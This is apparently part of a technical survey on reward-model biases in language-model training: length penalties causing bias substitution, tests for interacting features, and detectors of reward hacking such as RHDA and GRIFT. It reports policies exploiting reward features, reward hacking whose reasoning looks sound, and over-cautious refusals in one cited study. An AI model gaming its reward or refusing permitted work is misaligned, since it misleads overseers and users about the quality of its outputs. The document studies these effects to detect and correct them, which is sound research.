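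| Feature | Trained on the full score | Trained with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.4 | 1.0 |

We get each feature's average by multiplying every feature's points by its correlation with that feature, adding up the results, and dividing by β. Rewarding length lowered confidence by half a point and raised accuracy by 0.4, so removing that reward undoes both effects. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of side effect reward bias substitution. It can occur with a fully additive score.

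In this calculation, removing the reward for one feature doesn't necessarily shift training pressure to another. If length were independent of confidence, removing the reward for length wouldn't change confidence.

However, some training algorithms divide the scores by their standard deviation, so removing one feature increases the pressure on those that remain, even if they are unrelated to it. If two independent features contribute equally to the score, removing one reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41, so the other counts 1.41 times as much after the division.

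### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They sampled four responses per prompt, each at most 256 tokens long, and set β to 0.02. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

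| Measure | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of being right | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

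Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. At λ = 8, the fall in open-question accuracy, the rise in confidence and the fall in AUC were all statistically significant. At λ = 4, the changes were at or near the threshold for significance.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. "Overconfident" describes this result correctly, but readers may take it to mean that the change was mainly in confidence. The accuracy figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

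Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging and the reward model already favors confident wording. That fits earlier tests, in which this reward model penalized hedges heavily. But they didn't check whether confidence affected the scores more in the new policy's responses, or whether the policy refused more questions.

The penalty also did more than cancel a bonus for length. Training without it lengthened the average response by only 12 tokens, while training with λ = 8 made the average response 22 tokens shorter than the untrained model's. Because λ was fixed rather than estimated from the reward model's reliance on length, the final reward may have favored short responses. This overcorrection, rather than a shift towards confidence, could explain some of the lost accuracy.

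Agreement with the user is a useful check on the theory. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might make a policy more agreeable. In the training runs, how often the policy gave up right answers when the user objected did not change significantly. But giving in to an objection is different from endorsing someone's behavior, and the untrained model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase.

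Miao and colleagues had earlier tested a similar length penalty on three other language models. Lamparth and colleagues report that quality still declined late in training in those tests, and that the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. So a length penalty may not always make the same feature worse.

### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing two optimal policies, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score. They check whether the repair changed true quality and whether it changed the average of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about true quality once we know the prompt and the other features.

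| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They put the λ = 8 runs in the bottom right cell, counting stated confidence as spurious and accuracy on open questions as true quality.

Partial corrections can distinguish two possible causes of overcorrection. If subtracting half of the estimated term improves quality but subtracting all of it doesn't, the full correction was too large. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried real information. Length often does, because a longer answer may be more complete.

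The definition counts a change in either direction. A length penalty that also made responses less flattering, without changing their quality, would count as neutral substitution in the table, although most developers would be pleased with the result. The direction in which each feature moved is therefore worth reporting along with the class.

The choice of audit set can also change the class. If the score contains an interaction or a curve, two audit sets give different estimates of reliance and therefore different corrected scores. In a simulation with a curved term, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the target feature in the audit set. One value led to contaminated success and another to harmful substitution.

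### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed audit set can reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Their proof uses an additive score like the one above, the sum of length, confidence, and accuracy, where true quality is accuracy alone. The correction removes length, and the three features are independent in the audit set.

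They then apply the same correction to four reference policies that differ only in how length goes together with the other two features. With β = 1, and 0.25 as one of the values that the proof allows in the third row, the results are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
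| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, score, correction and true quality are the same in all four rows, so any test based only on them gives the same result for each row. Adding more features or harder examples to the audit set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

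In the third row, confidence falls, so the proof's example of harmful substitution doesn't involve a second bias getting worse. Changing the correlation with confidence to −0.5 fixes this, because confidence then rises by 0.5 and the rest of the argument still works.

A test that doesn't account for the policy can't predict an outcome that depends on it, which makes the result less surprising. Lamparth and colleagues note an exception when the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known. A tester can then estimate what training will do by weighting each response by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

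To classify a repair, developers need to measure true quality and the other features in trained policies' responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that the correction succeeded. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on the policy's quality.

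### Do repairs add up?

A developer who has separate corrections for length and jargon will want to apply both. Whether the corrections have additive effects is the same question as whether the features do. The ideal test is also factorial, comparing the reward model with no correction, each correction alone, and both together.

Bharadwaj and colleagues come close to this. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the response that people had rejected, and trained four reward models further on the altered pairs. They did this for each feature separately, then for length, jargon and vagueness together. The table shows how often the reward models scored the version with more of the feature higher:

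| Feature | Before | Retrained on this feature | Retrained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Jargon | 48% | 22% | 23% |
| Vagueness | 61% | 31% | 39% |

The joint repair worked nearly as well as the separate ones for length and jargon, and somewhat less well for vagueness. That difference may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the separate repairs extend about 13 to 15 points either way. The joint training also used 500 altered pairs per feature, versus 750 or 1,000 in the separate runs. Joint training lowered the average score on RewardBench, a general test, by about 0.9%.

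These results show no sign that the repairs interfere much with each other, but Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report cross-effects, such as whether retraining on length alone changed the preference for jargon. If it did, some of the joint effect on jargon came from the length pairs, and a developer who applied two full-strength corrections one after the other could overcorrect.

Correcting a single bias can also overshoot. The reward models already chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, and retraining against flattery reduced their preference by another 7.9 points. Disagreement with people's choices rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although neither change was statistically significant. The training pairs always penalize the feature, so they lower the score whether or not it was too high.

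Linear corrections add up, and their order doesn't matter, if developers estimate all the coefficients in one formula and subtract the terms from the same score. Lamparth and colleagues note that this no longer holds if the corrections are of different kinds, if they are non-linear, or if developers recompute the directions after each step.

Projections need more care because directions inside a network are rarely at right angles. Suppose a network's internal state has two numbers, the direction for length is (1, 0), and the direction for hedging is (0.6, 0.8). A response with the state (0, 1) has no length component, so projecting out length leaves it unchanged. Projecting out hedging then turns it into (−0.48, 0.36), which reintroduces the length component that the first projection was meant to remove.

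Fein and colleagues avoid this by first adjusting the directions to be at right angles. The second direction becomes (0, 1), and removing both directions leaves (0, 0). This removes both features completely, along with anything else the network stored in those two dimensions.

The combined correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, no more than correcting for length alone did. But accuracy on a fixed audit set can't show whether each bias stays corrected when the corrections are combined, or what a policy would learn from the corrected scores.

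### Giving up accuracy on easy pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweight the training comparisons, as described earlier, instead of correcting the score. To choose the weights, they sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and record each copy's errors on the training comparisons and on RM-Bench. If copies that do well on a comparison also tend to do well on Hard pairs, where the wrong response has the better style, giving that comparison more weight should improve accuracy on Hard. They combine these estimates into one weight per comparison, aiming to raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy.

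One version of the method sets three targets, for Easy, Normal and Hard. The other sets fifteen, with separate targets for each of five kinds of prompt. The results are averages over five seeds:

| Accuracy | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
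| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

Losing accuracy on Easy isn't necessarily a defect, because the right response in those pairs also has the better style, and a style bonus helps the reward model pick it for the wrong reason. If the score were additive and Wang and colleagues had removed the style bonus completely, accuracy on all three sets would be 70.6%, Normal's original figure. Easy would lose 17 points and Hard would gain 28.

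With three targets, Easy lost 14 points, which was most of that amount, while Hard gained 14, only half of what was possible. This is a worse trade-off than removing a style bonus from an additive score should produce. Part of the reason is the drop in performance, described earlier, on harmless requests that sound harmful.

Using the fifteen targets gave a better trade-off on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose by 10 points on Hard and fell by less than 6 on Easy. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, which wasn't a target, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these reward models, so we don't know which one would lead to better responses.

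### Which repairs could remove an interaction

Subtracting a length penalty can't remove an interaction, whether the penalty is a fixed number of points per word or a curve. FiMi-RM, the method by Zhao and colleagues that produced the length curves in the first section, handles curvature by training the reward model until its scores no longer correlate with the fitted curve. In all seven settings listed in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained with FiMi-RM did better on length-controlled comparisons and wrote shorter responses. But the curve depends only on length, so it can't represent a length bonus that applies only to wrong answers or certain requests. If longer responses are also better on average, a score uncorrelated with length must penalize length directly, as in the earlier example with confidence.

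Retraining could in principle remove an interaction, because it can change anything in the network. But Bharadwaj and colleagues used altered pairs that are poorly suited to removing one, since the added feature always appears in the response that people had rejected. If the feature is jargon, for example, a reward model could fit these pairs by penalizing jargon everywhere or only in poor answers. The training data would also need good answers with added jargon to distinguish the two.

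Patterning with fifteen targets can change the interaction between style and prompt type because it sets a separate target for each type. It could target other interactions if a benchmark had separate scores for the relevant combinations of features.

Projection usually leaves interactions in place, but projecting out a different direction would remove them. In the earlier example with three internal numbers, we can calculate the difference between hedged and direct answers separately for correct and wrong answers. Subtracting one difference from the other gives (0, 0, 4), which points exactly along the c × g term. Removing that direction deletes the interaction and keeps both main effects. This would be a mistake for hedging, because the interaction is the part worth keeping. Removing the interaction might suit a combination such as "Thank you. No problem!", where the bonus for the pair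 is what needs correcting.

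## How to detect exploitation of feature combinations during training

Developers can remove a harmful interaction only if they know which features it involves. Tests before training may miss the interaction, because few of the reference policy's responses contain the combination and testers may not think to create it. Training makes it easier to find, because a combination that the policy exploits becomes common in its responses.

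### What a monitor has to measure

In the earlier example, two independent features are worth half a point each, and a response with both earns one extra point. With β = 0.5, training raises the frequency of each feature from 20% to 71% of responses.

Charting how often each of two features appears can't show whether training is exploiting their combination, because both would also become more frequent if the score were a sum. Two features that each appear in half of all responses might appear together in 25% of them (an odds ratio of 1) or in 40% (an odds ratio of 16). Training on a sum leaves the odds ratio unchanged, while an interaction of γ points raises its logarithm by γ/β. The monitor should therefore compare each pair's odds ratio with its value in the reference policy.

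The monitor should also check whether an additive formula still explains the scores, but the fit can improve as the policy exploits an interaction. In this example, the best additive formula explains 86% of the variance in the scores before training and 94% afterwards. Most responses now have both features or neither, so points for the pair look much like points for each feature.

Two other signs are more useful. First, when we refit the additive formula after training, its coefficient for each feature rises from 0.7 to 1.1. Lamparth and colleagues note that an interaction makes such coefficients depend on the responses used to fit them. Second, the old formula underestimates the average score of the new responses, predicting 0.95 when the actual average is 1.30.

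Both signs can appear when nothing is wrong, because training also amplifies useful interactions, such as a bonus for hedging only when the answer is incorrect. To tell useful interactions from harmful ones, developers need a measure of quality other than the reward.

### A procedure

1. Before training, choose a fixed set of prompts and a list of features. Sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy, label their features and record their scores.
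2. At each checkpoint, sample responses to the same prompts and label them in the same way.
3. For every pair of features, compare the odds ratio with the reference policy's.
4. Predict the new scores with two surrogates fitted to the reference policy's responses, one additive and one with pairs of features. Then refit both and compare the coefficients.
5. Run factorial tests on the pairs that stand out, starting from the checkpoint's own responses.
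6. Measure quality with a test or judge that had no part in the reward.

Checkpoints need to be fairly close together, because checking only every 100 steps could miss most of the rise in an exploited feature's frequency. In CHERRL, an environment where Wang and colleagues planted one bias per training run, exploitation occurred in six runs. In five of them, the planted feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps after exploitation began. In the sixth, the planted feature was a demanding output format, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to.

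A thousand responses per checkpoint are enough for the example above, because the log odds ratio should change by 2, with a standard error of about 0.25. The change is much harder to measure when the features are rare. If two independent features each start in 2% of responses, we expect fewer than one response in a thousand to have both, so we can barely estimate the starting odds ratio.

If the additive surrogate predicts the new scores badly and the surrogate with pairs predicts them well, an interaction is a likely reason. If both predict badly, the policy has probably changed in a way the list doesn't cover. The surrogate with pairs can also fail because it was fitted to too few examples of the combination before training.

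Developers should give the four versions from each factorial test to the outside judge as well as the reward model. If the reward model adds a point for the combination but the judge doesn't rate it any better, the policy has an incentive to use the combination without improving its responses in the judge's view. Developers can also check whether γ roughly equals β times the change in the log odds ratio. The two should match only if training has come close to the optimum and the algorithm doesn't rescale the scores.

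| Odds ratio compared with the reference policy | Factorial test of the reward model | Quality outside the reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Bonus for the combination | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting the combination |
| Higher | Bonus for the combination | Rising | The combination may be useful |
| Higher | No bonus | Any | Something else links the two features |
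| Unchanged | Not needed | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting separate terms or unlisted features |

Many real improvements can raise overall quality despite one bad combination, so the judge's verdict on the four versions is better evidence than the overall trend.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure in published experiments. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues tracked a planted feature throughout training, but they computed its odds ratio with success at the task, not with another feature. Lamparth and colleagues measured several features and accuracy in trained policies. Other researchers have fitted surrogates and run factorial tests, but on fixed collections of responses. Only the formulas support three of the steps: comparing feature pairs across checkpoints, applying old surrogates to a changing policy, and using the results to choose factorial tests.

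### False alarms

Some features, such as headings and lists, naturally occur together. Their odds ratio is already high in the reference policy, so the comparison avoids most false alarms of this kind, but not all. Suppose 2% of responses are step-by-step guides before training. Bold text and lists each appear in 90% of guides and 5% of other responses, independently within each group. The reward model gives two points for being a guide and nothing for bold text or lists. With β = 0.5, training raises the share of guides to 53%, and the odds ratio between bold text and lists rises from 7 to 38 even though the reward model has no interaction between them. A factorial test would show this, because adding bold text and a list to an ordinary answer wouldn't change its score.

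Pooling responses to different kinds of prompts can have the same effect. Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes and half ask for legal advice. After training, two features each appear in 80% of the recipes and 10% of the legal answers, independently within each kind. The odds ratio is 1 within each kind but 8.8 for all the responses together, which is higher than the 7.4 produced by the real interaction in the first example.

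The remedy is to compare responses to the same prompt and then combine the results across prompts with a standard formula, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. A fixed set of prompts is better for this than ordinary training logs, which usually contain different prompts at each step, so a change in the mix of prompts can look like a change in the policy.

Testing every pair of features also produces false positives. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so even if nothing has changed, tests at the 5% level will flag nine or ten pairs on average at every checkpoint. Dividing the threshold by 190 (the Bonferroni correction) prevents this, but then the monitor needs about 2.6 times as many responses to detect a change of the same size. Groups of three are worse, since twenty features form 1,140 of them.

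When Lamparth and colleagues track several features, they deliberately don't correct for the number of tests, because they would rather have false alarms than miss a shift to another bias. That is reasonable for five features but less so for 190 pairs. A compromise is to flag pairs at the 5% level and then test them with factorial experiments on new responses, correcting the threshold only for the number of flagged pairs. Waiting for a pair to stand out at several checkpoints gives limited protection against false alarms, because every comparison uses the same sample from the reference policy, and an unlucky sample can cause the same false alarm each time. Taking a larger sample from the reference policy is an easy precaution.

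The procedure also can't find feature combinations that aren't on the list. Few people would have listed "Thank you" followed by "No problem", the phrase that raised one preference model's score. An unlisted combination would appear only as a rise in score that neither surrogate predicts, and a real improvement in quality could look the same. Developers could read the responses whose scores most exceed the predictions and look for something they share. Several published methods could help, although none of the six works discussed below reports testing whether two response features interact.

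### Tracking several features in the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations are the closest to the procedure above. They advise developers who correct a reward model to train a policy on it briefly, or use the reward model to pick the best of several responses, and then report how the average of each feature changed and whether true quality changed. The features should include at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and preferably also formatting, hedging and position effects.

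They also recommend using at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another. The quality judge should not share the reward's specification, or it will tend to give high scores to the same responses the reward does. Developers should report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, because ranking accuracy doesn't measure changes in scale.

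The method takes a trained policy, a list of features and a measure of quality, and returns a verdict on the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the exact values of these changes are enough to distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution and overcorrection. The proof assumes that developers know which features are spurious and can measure true quality. The verdict covers only the listed features, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel".

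They acknowledge that averages can miss changes that leave the mean unchanged, but expect this to matter little for length, confidence and agreement with the user. It matters a great deal for combinations of features. Adding "has both features" to the list would help only partly, because that average can also rise when the score is a sum. Developers would still need the odds ratio to distinguish additive scores from those with interactions.

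### Searching for biases nobody listed

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to look for biases without a predefined list. The method needs only prompts and the ability to score responses, and it produces plain-English descriptions of the biases.

A language model first reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature. The method records the average change in the reward model's score and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the score and the judge prefers the version without it. The method keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

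In one chain of candidates for Skywork-Llama-8B, the search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points. It then tried repeated words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. The search ended at triple spaces, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. In another case, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about events that never happened when the answers included made-up quotations. A broader follow-up test found that adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time.

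The search covered 20 topics, and 17 candidates from 7 of them reached the final test on new prompts. Of these, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Several rounds of variation seemed to work better than proposing the same number of candidates at once, but the researchers ran each version of the search only once.

The method tests one description at a time. If a description named a combination of features, the test would show whether the combination raises the score, but not whether it raises the score by more than the sum of its parts' effects. That requires also scoring each part alone. The researchers did find one interaction between a feature and the prompt. Skywork-Llama-8B strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but had no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts.

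Repeating the search on the policy's responses partway through training would give it a better chance of finding combinations that are rare at the start. When the researchers planted biases to see what the search would miss, it worked best if a fair share of the sampled responses had the feature and a fair share didn't. Two independent features that each appear in 20% of responses appear together in only 4%, so a search before training would probably miss the combination. Repeating the search would also show which biases matter in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the reference policy hardly ever writes such text. Triple spacing is probably one of those biases.

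### Explaining individual comparisons

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The explainer reads the prompt and both responses and lists behaviours that the reward model seems to favour, such as giving the answer before any commentary.

The explainer learns mostly from tests of its own explanations. A second language model adds the behaviour described in the explanation to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first change raises the score and the second lowers it, the explanation passes both tests, and further training makes the explainer more likely to write similar ones. With the reward model FsfairX and an explainer of four billion parameters, the share of explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without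 this training. Across three reward models and three explainers, the trained versions passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time.

Interactions could cause some of those failures. Suppose a behaviour raises the score only in responses that also have a second feature, and only the higher-scoring response has that feature. Removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response then lowers its score, but adding it to the other response has no effect. In the best case above, 10% of explanations passed only the removal test and 17% passed only the addition test. Poor rewriting could also explain these results. But He and colleagues treat every such explanation as a failure, so their training discourages the explainer from reporting behaviours that work only in combination. The rejected explanations may be the best place to look for interactions.

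He and colleagues identified six possible biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, from 50 of its comparisons. These include preferences for more assertive wording and for precise statements of uncertainty. The tests changed one behaviour at a time, so we can't tell whether the model gives separate points for each or favours assertiveness in some answers and stated uncertainty in others.

Retraining RM-Mistral-7B on pairs that put these behaviours into the rejected response raised its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

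### Searching for wrongly scored responses

REFORM searches for reward model failures without trying to describe them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a policy trained on people's preferences. As it writes a response, they repeatedly choose one of its most likely next tokens that keeps the text fluent but gives it a low score. The result should be a response that people would like despite its low score. To find bad responses with high scores, they train a policy on reversed preferences and steer it towards high scores.

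The search uses the score of the whole text, so it could find a combination nobody had listed. But it builds the text one token at a time, using only the score so far. If the first half of a combination lowers the score on its own, the search may discard it before reaching the second half.

Pathmanathan and Huang altered responses from the most influential 5% of training pairs, added the failures they found to the training data and retrained the reward model. The new model was more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalisation, but slightly less robust to capitalisation alone. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both datasets concern safety, and the altered features were mostly ways of disguising or burying harmful words.

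Pathmanathan and Huang's method outputs a set of examples, but they say it doesn't find the reasons for the failures. To look for interactions, a developer could label the features of these examples and check which pairs occur together more often than in the policy's ordinary responses. The developer would then run a factorial test on those pairs.

### Reading the training logs

CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because Wang and colleagues know roughly when the policy in each run began to exploit the planted bias. Their detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores logged at each training step, but not the separate bonus for the planted feature. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes what the policy might be exploiting and writes code to measure it. It then narrows down when the exploitation began and reports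 that step with supporting evidence.

| Detector | Total error over the runs it detected, in steps | Runs missed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with four different models | 198 to 420 | 0 |
| Monitor that judges each step separately | 217 | 3 |
| The same monitor with access to scores | 300 | 3 |

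The errors totaled 120 steps over six runs, an average of 20 per run, and 82 of those steps came from the run with the planted format, where exploitation began gradually. The results suggest that comparing different stages of training matters more than seeing the scores. For example, a response full of self-praise is suspicious if responses from earlier in training contained none, though it may look harmless by itself.

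All six runs in this comparison contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias. RHDA can write any analysis, so it could compute an odds ratio between two features. Planting a bonus for a combination of features in CHERRL would test whether it does.

### Gradient fingerprints

A policy can exploit a reward while its written reasoning looks sound. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for signs of this inside the policy. Their method, GRIFT, requires the prompts, the responses with their reasoning, and the policy's weights.

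For each response, GRIFT calculates how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. It compresses this gradient, a very long list of numbers, into a shorter list called the fingerprint, then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A person or a strong language model reads 16 typical responses from each group and decides which group contains the hacking. GRIFT then scores every response by how close its fingerprint is to that group.

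The researchers tested GRIFT on tasks where a program checks the final answer. In the mathematics and coding tasks, they hid a hint to the answer in the prompt. In the logic task, the policy could guess among the options. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacking responses detected. GRIFT scored about 80% on both logic and code. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the policy can answer scored about 60% on both, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, but its performance dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacking, because it tends to form groups of similar size.

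GRIFT doesn't need a list of features, so in principle it could separate responses that exploit a combination from the rest. But Wang and colleagues did not test it with a learned reward model, where exploitation is usually a matter of degree and no hidden hint separates honest responses from dishonest ones. In that setting, GRIFT might instead separate long responses from short ones, or recipes from legal advice. Even if it did isolate the exploitation in one group, developers would still have to work out which features those responses share, and then test whether the reward model gives extra points for having them together.
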